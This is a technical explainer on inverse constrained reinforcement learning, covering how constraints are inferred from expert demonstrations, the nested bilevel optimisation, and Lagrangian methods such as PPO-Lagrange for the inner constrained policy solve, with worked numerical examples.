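# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning: its nested optimisation and the cost of the inner constrained solve

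## Constrained decision problems and learning constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers unstated rules from behaviour. Given recordings of an expert and a statement of the expert's goal, a learner infers which places or actions the expert treated as off limits. Driving is a typical use. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people settle on a speed and a gap to the next car that depend on traffic, weather and social norms. Such limits are hard to write down as a formula. The standard algorithms alternate between revising a guess at the constraint and training an agent that obeys the guess. The training step is itself a hard optimisation problem, and the algorithm must solve it repeatedly.

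### Rewards, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. Running the policy for a fixed number of steps produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, τ. The return r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Most authors also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that passes. The expected return J(π) is the average of r(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest J(π), mostly by trial and error.

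A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget δ. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a trajectory. The problem is now to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ δ.

Suppose a kitchen robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it breaks a plate. If δ = 0, the robot must never break one, and the constraint is hard. Setting δ = 0.1 makes the constraint soft and allows the robot to break an average of one plate every ten runs. A soft constraint limits only the average, so a policy can have an occasional terrible run and still comply, provided such runs are rare enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point when distinguishing hard from soft constraints.

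### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the learner has the reward, a set of demonstrations, and the decision process without its cost function. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as finding a cost function under which an optimal policy would generate those demonstrations. The decision process is usually a simulator, so the learner can try actions and watch the results but has no equations for the dynamics. Constrained inverse optimal control, a neighbouring approach from control engineering, typically needs such equations, which it uses to check the demonstrations directly against the mathematical conditions that any constrained optimum satisfies. ICRL forgoes this direct check in order to be more general. As a result, according to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*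 (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), it needs heavy computation and a great deal of exploration, during which the learner may behave unsafely.

The reward is assumed to be known because, if both the reward and the constraint are open, too many pairs of them explain the same behaviour. A driver who never exceeds 100 km/h may face a speed limit or may dislike speed. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, defend the assumption for robotics, where the reward is often just for a short path or a short time to the goal. They also require that the known reward contain no penalty for breaking the hidden constraint.

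Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle to a fixed goal. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and used a reward that favoured short paths, which they took from earlier walks across the same space when it was empty. Under that reward the volunteers should have walked more or less straight, but they curved round the middle, so something there was probably in the way. The algorithm found a central obstacle. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked, because its other constraints already made visits to them unlikely, and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

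The evidence for a constraint is the difference between what the expert did and what would have earned more reward. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) state the rule that actions a pure reward-maximiser takes but the expert does not are likely to be forbidden. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea by generating higher-reward variations of each demonstration and using them as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour.

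### How strong the evidence is

Putting a number on this takes a model of an expert who is good but imperfect. Most ICRL work uses the maximum-entropy policy, which follows each trajectory with probability

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) · 1(τ) / Z.

Here 1(τ) equals 1 if the trajectory respects the constraint and 0 if it does not, and Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how closely the expert optimises: at β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the expert approaches optimal behaviour. The policy is called maximum-entropy because, among all policies that respect the constraint, it maximises J(π) + H(π)/β, where the entropy H(π) measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. Anwar and colleagues prove this for the unconstrained case using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from any policy π to the maximum-entropy policy,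 which is zero only when the two agree. They write this divergence as log Z − β(J(π) + H(π)/β). Since log Z is fixed, the policy that minimises the divergence also maximises J(π) + H(π)/β. The formula for P(τ) is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Many authors fold β into the reward, which amounts to setting β = 1.

The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example with two routes. A short route earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. With no constraint and β = 1, the maximum-entropy policy picks the detour with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, so five detours in a row have a probability of about 0.0014. Forbidding the short route raises that probability to 1, roughly 700 times higher. If the detour had earned only 0.1 less than the short route, the constraint would make the same five demonstrations about 41 times more likely. If the short route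 had earned only 4, the demonstrations would provide almost no evidence for the constraint, because forbidding that route would raise their probability only from 0.97 to 1.

So demonstrations give almost no evidence of a constraint that doesn't reduce the expert's reward. In a synthetic grid world, Scobee and Sastry forbade a diagonal move that led away from the goal, and their algorithm never identified the constraint, because no sensible agent would have made that move anyway.

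A penalty could explain the detour as well as a prohibition does. A penalty of 1.5 on the short route reduces its value to 8.5, less than the detour's 9. However, the two explanations can lead to different behaviour when the task changes. If the detour now earns 8, an agent with the learned penalty takes the short route, while an agent with the learned constraint still avoids it. This is the main argument for learning a constraint when the aim is to carry a safety rule over to new tasks.

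### Why the best fit can be useless

The likelihood of the demonstrations is a poor guide to the constraint because it favours forbidding too much. The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, so a constraint that forbids none of the demonstrations affects the likelihood only through Z. Every further prohibition removes terms from Z and raises the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that, with no limit on the candidate constraints, the best fit always forbids every state-action pair missing from the data, whether or not it is unsafe. For the volunteers, that means the entire floor apart from the squares they stepped on. Such a constraint accounts for all 16 walks but fails when somebody starts from another corner.

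To avoid inferring constraints that forbid too much, researchers penalise large constraints, add prohibitions one at a time and stop when the fit barely improves, or, as Kim and colleagues do, pool demonstrations from several tasks so that the data cover more of the safe region. These measures help, but researchers still cannot use the demonstrations to distinguish between two constraints that differ only in states that the expert never visits.

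A policy that behaves like the expert is weak evidence that the learned constraint is right. In the benchmark study by Liu and colleagues, most algorithms learned policies close to the expert's on small grid maps, but in most settings their learned constraint was larger than the true one. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint with a simulated four-legged robot, then imposed it on a point-like robot and on the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Their own method reached expert-level performance on both. Two simpler baselines, one of which had matched the expert on the original robot, committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though the test ended an episode at the first violation.

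### A problem inside a problem

On a grid, a constraint can be a list of forbidden squares. A robot's positions and speeds are continuous and can't be listed this way, so Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network, the feasibility function ζ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 indicates how permissible an action is in a state. The learned cost is 1 − ζ, and the product of ζ along a trajectory replaces 1(τ). Since the network never outputs exactly 1, every action has some small cost and no policy can meet a budget of exactly zero. They therefore formulate the hard constraint they want as a soft one with a very small budget.

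Fitting ζ is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation problem has another among its constraints. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the general form as minimising F(x, y) over x and y, where y must itself minimise f(x, y) for the given x. In ICRL, the outer variable x holds the parameters of ζ, and F measures how poorly the demonstrations fit. The inner variable y is the policy, and the inner problem, which changes with x, is to maximise reward while keeping the learned cost within budget. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) notes that bilevel problems can be very difficult even when every function in them is convex. Many texts call the outer problem "upper" and the inner one "lower", but the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues reverses these labels. Some authors count a third level because the Lagrange multiplier usually used to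 enforce the inner constraint is a weight that must also be optimised.

Many experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers fresh data with the current policy and then improves that policy under a clipped objective that discourages large changes. Others use soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience to train value estimates and a policy that maximises reward plus entropy.

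### The benchmark robots

A constraint learned from real drivers cannot be checked against the rules they actually follow, so the benchmark of Liu and colleagues starts from constraints that the researchers chose themselves. They took five control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and limited each robot's position along the x-axis. They then trained experts with a cost signal for breaking the limit and recorded their runs, by default keeping only those without a violation. These experts are not always optimal, and an ICRL algorithm outperformed them on some of the easier tasks.

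| Environment | Robot | Permitted region | Reward | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | two-legged runner | x ≥ −3 | distance moved per step, less a penalty for large actions | 1,000 |
| Blocked Ant | four-legged walker | x ≥ −3 | distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced | 500 |
| Biased Pendulum | cart balancing a pole | x ≥ −0.015 | 0.1 per step at x ≥ 0, rising to 1 at x ≤ −0.01 | 100 |
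| Blocked Walker | two-legged walker | x ≥ −3 | as for Half-Cheetah | 500 |
| Blocked Swimmer | three-segment swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | as for Half-Cheetah | 500 |

The limits are placed where they restrict an agent that pursues only the reward. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker move backwards more easily than forwards, so an agent that knows only the reward tends to run backwards past −3. The swimmer moves forwards more easily, so its limit is in front of it. The pendulum's cart earns the full reward only at or to the left of −0.01, and only a strip 0.005 wide in that region is legal. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later ran experiments on the same environments.

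The benchmark has two metrics. The violation rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot breaks the true constraint at least once, so a single step over the line counts as much as an episode spent entirely beyond it. The feasible reward is the reward that the robot collects before its first violation. (Some of the paper's captions describe it instead as the reward from episodes without any violation, which is a stricter count.)

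The violation rate and the feasible reward need to be read together, because a robot that barely moves is safe. On Blocked Walker, a baseline that adds the logarithm of ζ to the reward had no violations and a feasible reward of about 28, while the maximum-entropy method violated the limit in 19% of episodes and collected about 127. The maximum-entropy method's violation rate was 40% on Half-Cheetah, 73% on the pendulum, 88% on Swimmer and zero on Ant, so the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for the Half-Cheetah rate. With five random seeds per virtual environment, a gap of ten points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

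## Why every constraint update needs a new constrained policy

An ICRL algorithm revises its constraint by comparing the expert's demonstrations, which are fixed, with the trajectories a competent agent would produce if the current guess at the constraint were correct. Those trajectories change with every revision, because an agent barred from one route takes another, so the algorithm has to recompute the agent's policy each time. On a small grid, it can do this exactly.

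### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry begin with no constraints and add them one at a time. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature, meaning a property that several states can share. A candidate that no demonstration violates shrinks the normalising constant Z by a fraction p, where p is the probability that a maximum-entropy agent would violate the candidate at least once. This raises the average log-likelihood of a demonstration by −log(1 − p), so the best of these candidates is the one with the largest p.

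To find p, the algorithm first works backwards from the last time step to obtain the maximum-entropy policy. It then works forwards from the start, tracking the share of trajectories that have met each candidate so far. Scobee and Sastry adapted this forward pass from an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues that counts every visit, changing it to count each trajectory only once because a single visit is enough to break a constraint.

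After adding the best candidate, the algorithm recomputes the policy and all the shares, because the new constraint makes the original list out of date. Suppose two squares, X and Y, lie on the same straight path, and 60% of trajectories pass through both, so both top the list with p = 0.6. Once the algorithm forbids X, those trajectories are gone, and forbidding Y as well would achieve nothing. The remaining trajectories become more probable. A detour that accounted for 10% of trajectories now accounts for 25%, and the squares along it may be the next ones worth forbidding.

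Adding constraints one at a time is an approximation, used because finding the best combination of several is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently on every large problem). Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the chosen constraints exclude at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would exclude. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

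The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories. Adding one constraint again reduces the divergence by −log(1 − p), so Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a p of about 9.5%. The algorithm therefore ignores any prohibition that fewer than about one agent in ten would run into, which is why it never found the forbidden diagonal move in the synthetic grid world. With 100 demonstrations on that 9-by-9 grid, it did find a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then a forbidden state, and it computed a new policy before each choice.

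### The likelihood gradient

Anwar and colleagues keep the same likelihood but replace the search through candidates with gradient ascent on the parameters θ of the feasibility function. For N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z(θ),

where ζ(τ) is the product of ζ(s, a) along the trajectory, and Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

The gradient of L is the direction in which to change θ so that the likelihood rises fastest. The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on θ, so they drop out, and the log ζ(τᵢ) terms are easy to differentiate. That leaves log Z. By the chain rule,

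∇log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) dτ.

Since ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ, this equals

∇log Z = ∫ [exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] ∇log ζ(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is the probability of τ under the maximum-entropy policy for the current ζ. Call that policy π_θ. The integral is then an average over the trajectories that π_θ produces, and the full gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − E[∇log ζ(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ.

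An outer update raises ζ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the policy's. Where the two overlap, the effects cancel. If the policy's trajectories have the same distribution as the expert's, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

The average over π_θ comes entirely from the normalising constant, and it forces the algorithm to solve for a new policy. Computing this average exactly would require an integral over every possible trajectory, which is infeasible for a robot with 18 state variables. The algorithm can instead estimate it by running a policy in a simulator and averaging the results, provided that the policy samples from the right distribution. Since ζ appears inside the square brackets, every outer update changes the distribution that the next update needs to sample from.

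Anwar and colleagues also penalise 1 − ζ(τ) on both the expert's and the policy's trajectories, which pulls ζ back towards 1 where the evidence for a constraint is weak.

The policy that Anwar and colleagues train only approximates π_θ, even when training converges. Their constrained solver keeps the learned cost within a small budget by adjusting a multiplier λ, and they argue in an appendix that its solution is the maximum-entropy policy. But that argument chooses a separate λ for each trajectory, while the solver uses one λ for all of them. With a single λ, the solver weights a trajectory by exp(β r(τ) − βλ(1 − ζ(τ))), whereas the gradient requires exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ). The two agree if ζ(τ) is always 0 or 1 and λ is very large, but no single λ makes them agree across the values in between. Anwar and colleagues also set the weight of the entropy term to zero in all their experiments, so they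 trained the policies only to maximise reward within the budget, not to spread their choices as a maximum-entropy policy does.

### An example with three routes

Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the expert always takes B. Let β = 1, and suppose the learner adjusts ζ separately for each route. The table shows how often the maximum-entropy policy takes each route, as a share of trips, first with no constraint and then after outer updates have reduced ζ(A) to 0.1.

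| Route | Reward | Expert's share | Policy's share, every ζ = 1 | Policy's share, ζ(A) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.166 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.610 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The gradient with respect to log ζ for a route is the expert's share of that route minus the policy's share. At the start, the gradient is −0.665 for A and only −0.090 for C. Once ζ(A) has fallen to 0.1, the gradient is −0.166 for A and −0.224 for C, so the update now lowers log ζ(C) more than log ζ(A).

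A learner that kept using the original policy would miss this. Its stale policy would overstate the case against A fourfold and understate the pressure on C by a factor of 2.5. The error also gets worse with further updates. With fresh policies, the pressure on A fades as the policy stops going there, and at ζ(A) = 0.01 it is only about 0.02. With the stale policy it stays at 0.665 however low ζ(A) falls, so log ζ(A) keeps dropping for no reason. (Reweighting the old trajectories can correct some of this, at the price of noisier estimates.)

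Forbidding C raises the likelihood, even though C's low reward is enough to explain why the expert avoids it. This is because the maximum-entropy policy still takes C on 27% of trips when A is completely forbidden, while the expert never takes it. Much of the gain comes from assuming such a careless expert. With β = 5, the policy would take C on fewer than 1% of trips, and forbidding C would barely raise the likelihood.

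### Samples from the solver, but no derivative through it

In most bilevel problems, the gradient of the outer objective F(x, y) includes the effect of the outer variable x on the inner solution y, so an algorithm also has to estimate how y would change if x changed slightly. In ICRL, this would mean estimating how a fully trained policy would have differed under a slightly different ζ, but the likelihood gradient doesn't require this estimate.

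The likelihood needs no such estimate because log Z is itself the best value achievable in a policy problem:

log Z(θ) = max over π of { β J(π) + H(π) + E[log ζ(τ)] }, with τ drawn from π.

A small change in θ affects this maximum directly, through log ζ, and indirectly, by changing which policy is best. At the optimum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the objective, so the indirect effect vanishes and the gradient of the maximum is the average of ∇log ζ over the best policy's trajectories. This result, known in economics as the envelope theorem, requires the policy to be optimal, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a poorly trained policy.

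The problem returns with a different outer objective, such as minimising the squared difference between the expert's share of trips on A and the policy's. The gradient then depends on how the policy's share changes with ζ(A). A formula gives this rate of change for three routes, but there isn't one for a neural network that has trained for millions of steps.

The optimal policy may not change smoothly with ζ. Suppose there are two fast routes with equal reward and nearly equal learned cost, and a slow route with no cost. An agent that maximises reward within a tight cost budget uses the whole budget on whichever fast route has the slightly lower cost. A tiny change in ζ can reverse which cost is lower, and the agent then switches entirely from one fast route to the other.

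Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, discuss this difficulty in general and list ICRL among the affected problems. A constrained policy problem can have several optimal policies and several valid multipliers, and its solution can change abruptly with the outer variable, so the usual formulas for differentiating a solution don't apply. They avoid this by redefining the outer objective as the expected loss of the policy that the randomised training algorithm returns.

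They then replace every reward and cost that the algorithm sees during training with a random draw from two fixed values, choosing the probabilities so that the average stays the same. The outer variable then influences training only through those probabilities, so they can estimate the gradient from a record of the draws, without differentiating through any training step. However, they still have to run the inner algorithm from start to finish for every outer update.

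### The constraint game

Kim and colleagues arrive at the same alternation by a different route, without assuming that the expert follows the maximum-entropy formula. Their expert has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal. They start from a class F of candidate constraints that contains the true one, c*. Write C_c(π) for the expected total cost of policy π under candidate c, and π_E for the expert's policy. The aim is to

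maximise J(π) subject to C_c(π) ≤ C_c(π_E) for every c in F.

A policy that is at least as safe as the expert under every candidate is also at least as safe under the true constraint, even though the learner doesn't know which candidate that is. Checking every candidate is impossible if there are infinitely many, so Kim and colleagues turn the problem into a game. A constraint player looks for the candidate that makes the policy look worst relative to the expert, and a policy player responds. With a multiplier λ, the game is

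max over c and λ of min over π of { [J(π_E) − λ C_c(π_E)] − [J(π) − λ C_c(π)] }.

Each round of the algorithm begins with an inner solve, in which the learner trains a policy πᵢ to maximise reward with a budget equal to the expert's cost under the current candidate constraint cᵢ. The constraint player then picks the next candidate by maximising the gap between the learner's cost and the expert's, summed over all policies so far, minus a regulariser that limits how much the candidate changes between rounds. (Anwar and colleagues use a fixed, very small budget and compare the expert only with the latest policy.) After N rounds, the algorithm uses validation data to choose one of the N candidates.

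In the three-route example, this game ends quickly. With no constraint, the policy takes A. The constraint player then puts a cost on A and none on B. The expert's cost is therefore zero, which makes the budget zero, so the policy moves to B and matches the expert. C is never constrained, because a policy that only maximises reward doesn't take it. Adding an entropy term, which Kim and colleagues warn about, would change that. The policy would occasionally visit every reachable state, giving the constraint player an incentive to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

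### What the regret theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that the game leads to a safe policy, using the notion of regret from the theory of online decisions. Let T be the number of steps in an episode. In round i, a candidate c scores

ℓᵢ(c) = [C_c(πᵢ) − C_c(π_E)] / T,

the learner's excess cost per step. The regret is the difference between the average score of the best single candidate, chosen with hindsight, and the average score of the candidates that the constraint player actually picked. Call this average regret ε. The theorem states that at least one of the N candidates yields a policy π with

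C_c*(π) − C_c*(π_E) ≤ εT and J(π) ≥ J(π_E).

So the policy earns at least as much as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by at most εT.

The proof is short. The expert always meets a budget equal to its own cost, so the best policy within that budget can't earn less than the expert. For safety, note that πᵢ obeys the budget set by cᵢ, which means that ℓᵢ(cᵢ) is never positive. By the definition of regret, the best candidate in hindsight then has an average score of at most ε. The true constraint is in F, so its average score can't be higher than that. If the average excess cost over all rounds is at most εT, the excess in at least one round is too. (One line of the published proof has the two costs the wrong way round, but the argument survives the correction.)

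The second step of this argument fails without a new policy, because only a policy trained for cᵢ is sure to satisfy cᵢ's budget. If the learner reused the policy from round i − 1, the score ℓᵢ(cᵢ) would often be positive, since the constraint player selects cᵢ because earlier policies do badly under it. This would add the average of those positive scores to ε in the bound.

The guarantee assumes that F is convex, meaning that any blend of two candidates is also a candidate, and compact, which roughly means bounded and including its own edges. It also assumes that the inner solve is exact and that the learner knows the expert's expected cost exactly, although in practice the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. Neural networks don't form a convex class, so, as Hugessen and colleagues point out, large-scale applications often don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem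 also doesn't identify which of the N candidates is the good one.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be loose. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average regret of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 10. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the learned policy can violate the constraint on ten more steps per episode than the expert does. The standard regret guarantees for this kind of rule shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many inner solves.

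In experiments, the method did better than this worst case suggests. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot under a speed limit and, separately, under a limit on its position. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of the relevant variable, and it converged to the true limit in both tasks. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint was no longer exact, but the policy still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the policy's behaviour and not whether c equals c*. However, each result is based on only three random seeds.

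Pooling demonstrations from several tasks multiplies the number of inner solves, because each task has its own reward and so needs its own policy. In a maze with ten goals, each outer update required ten inner solves. The learned policies matched the experts on all ten tasks after one outer iteration, but recovering the layout of the walls took longer.

### When one update would be enough

With ideal data, one policy and one outer update would be enough. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider an expert who follows a maximum-entropy policy under the true constraint. They prove that a perfect classifier, trained once to tell the expert's states from those of an unconstrained maximum-entropy agent, identifies all the states from which failure is unavoidable. This set is usually larger than the set of failures, because it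 also includes states such as a car moving too fast to stop before it hits a tree.

The classifier, however, needs demonstrations that cover every state the expert might visit. On the three routes, an expert of this kind with β = 1 would avoid A and take C on 27% of trips. With enough demonstrations, C would appear among them and the classifier would forbid only A. But with five demonstrations, there is about a one in five chance that all of them take B, and a perfect classifier would then forbid C too. With limited data, there is a case for alternating between constraint and policy updates. Each new reward-seeking policy shows which of the remaining unvisited states would be worth visiting, so the learner can leave the others unconstrained.

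### Two levels or three

Authors disagree about how many levels this problem has. Qadri and colleagues treat the game as bilevel, with the choice of constraint outside and the constrained policies inside. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls the problem trilevel, with one level each for the cost function, the multiplier and the policy. Hugessen and colleagues also count three levels, and Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the typical view.

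The disagreement is about whether to count the multiplier λ as a separate choice. One could count it separately, since the formula for the game has three variables, or treat c and λ as a single choice, since both maximise the same expression. Hugessen and colleagues use the second reading to build a simpler algorithm.

Papers also differ on which level they call upper and which lower. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning with Applications* (2026) follows the usual convention for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the reward function at the upper level and the policy at the lower. Saxena and Aggarwal do the same for ICRL, with the constraint in place of the reward. The benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues reverses the labels. This may be because it describes ICRL as alternating between two objectives, where neither step is obviously inside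 the other.

"Lower level" can also refer to the constraint when the reward is unknown as well. In work by Liu and Zhu that the survey covers, the upper level learns the reward and the lower level learns the constraint.

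## How the inner constrained problem is solved

Most ICRL algorithms solve the inner problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces the limit on cost with a penalty proportional to cost. They then search for the multiplier at which the best policy under that penalty just meets the limit.

### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − δ), with λ ≥ 0.

The learner maximises L over policies and minimises it over λ. If a policy exceeds its budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. If the policy is under budget, L is lowest at λ = 0 and the cost term disappears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. With λ fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which PPO or SAC can handle.

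A dual step adjusts the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − δ)).

In the three-route example, suppose the learned constraint puts a cost of 1 on A and no cost on B or C. With a budget of 0.05, the policy may take A on one trip in twenty. The maximum-entropy policy for the reward r − λc takes A with probability

P(A) = exp(2 − λ) / (exp(2 − λ) + e + 1),

which equals 0.05 when λ is about 3.63. The table follows a learner that starts at λ = 0, uses a step size of 1 and computes the exact policy before every dual step.

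| Dual steps taken | λ | Policy's share of A | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.518 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 0.402 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 1.435 | 0.321 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 2.568 | 0.132 | 0.082 |

The steps shrink as the excess does, so it takes nearly 40 of them to bring A's share below 6%. A step size of 10 is faster but overshoots. The first step takes λ to 6.15, and after nine steps it has fallen to 3.76. The descent is slow because costs are never negative, so the policy can be under budget by at most δ and λ can fall by at most ηδ per step. With the very small budgets common in ICRL, λ takes a long time to fall after overshooting, and the policy is too cautious in the meantime.

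Smaller budgets also require a larger λ. A budget of 0.01 requires a λ of about 5.28. No finite λ satisfies a budget of zero, because P(A) is positive for every finite λ.

### PPO-Lagrange

PPO-Lagrange combines these dual steps with PPO. Liu and colleagues used it to train the benchmark's experts, and most of their ICRL baselines use it for the inner solve. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the reward and cost of every step. In an inner solve, the cost is 1 − ζ(s, a).
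2. Estimate two advantages for each action. The reward advantage is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that state, and the cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. Two separate value functions predict the usual amounts.
3. Subtract λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, and make actions with a high combined advantage more probable. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round. An optional entropy bonus keeps the policy from settling on a few actions too early.
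4. Fit the two value functions to the total rewards and costs that followed each state.
5. Take a dual step, using the average total cost of the episodes.
6. Return to step 1 with the new policy and multiplier.

Step 5 of the published listing uses the average cost advantage, but it should use the total cost, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average about zero whether or not the policy is over budget.

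Reward and cost have separate value functions because λ can change quickly. A single function trained to predict r − λc would be out of date after every dual step, whereas separate predictions of reward and cost stay valid. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give this argument in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause huge changes to the policy. At λ = 3.63, this gives reward a weight of 0.22 and cost a weight of 0.78.

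Small costs add up over long episodes. A robot that incurs a learned cost of 0.001 per step has a total cost of 1 after 1,000 steps. To stay within a budget of 0.01 over the same episode, its average ζ would have to be at least 0.99999. Anwar and colleagues define the cost of a whole trajectory as 1 − ζ(τ), which cannot exceed 1. Under this definition, the robot's cost would be about 0.63, still far above the budget of 0.01.

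For grid worlds, Liu and colleagues replace PPO with policy iteration. The algorithm computes the value of every state under the reward r − λc, switches each state to its best action, and repeats both until the policy stops changing. It then runs some episodes, measures their total cost and takes a dual step. Since it picks one best action per state, its policy is deterministic and cannot take A on exactly 5% of trips.

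### Full solves and interleaved updates

The tabular algorithm finishes optimising the policy before each update to the Lagrange multiplier (a dual step), while PPO-Lagrange updates the multiplier after every batch of episodes. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, compared the two approaches on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they found the exact best path before every dual step, the gap between the Lagrangian solution and the true optimum almost vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per dual step, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Both agents learned to use the safe bridge.

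Full solves can take too much computation for neural networks, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. With interleaving, however, λ responds to a policy that has not yet adapted to the previous λ. Convergence proofs usually handle this by making λ change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is always nearly optimal for the current λ. Stooke and colleagues note that the policy may then violate the constraint for many iterations before λ is large enough.

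Changing λ as fast as possible doesn't work either. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider minimising the Lagrangian over λ while the policy is frozen. The minimiser is zero if the policy is under budget and the highest permitted λ if it is over. Entropy makes the cost vary smoothly with λ, as in the table above, but only if the learner solves for a new policy at each λ.

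### Small problems as linear programmes

For a small problem with known dynamics, the learner can avoid this search altogether. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the policy spends taking action a in state s. With discount factor γ and starting distribution μ, the constrained problem is to

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ, ρ(s, a) ≥ 0, and, for every state s,

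Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′), summing over all s′ and a′.

The last line requires the time spent in a state to match the flow into it. The objective and all the constraints are linear in ρ, so standard software can find the exact optimum. The probability of taking action a in state s is then ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. A 7-by-7 grid with four moves has only 196 unknowns, but a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many. This method also requires the probabilities P, and ICRL usually has only a simulator instead.

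In the three-route example, the linear programme puts 5% of trips on A and 95% on B, for an expected reward of 1.05. Each extra unit of budget would move a trip from B to A and add 1 to the reward, so the correct multiplier is λ = 1. The maximum-entropy policy needs λ = 3.63 because its objective also includes entropy, and shifting a little probability onto a rarely used route adds a lot of entropy. Without the entropy term, any λ above 1 would enforce even a budget of zero. With it, the problem is still convex but no longer linear.

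### The zero duality gap

A learner that searches over prices solves the dual problem, which is to minimise

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

D(λ) is never below the true constrained optimum, because the best policy within budget is among the candidates and the term −λ(C(π) − δ) cannot lower its score. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and that optimum. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below budget (Slater's condition). This holds even though J(π) is not a concave function of the policy and many non-convex problems have a positive gap.

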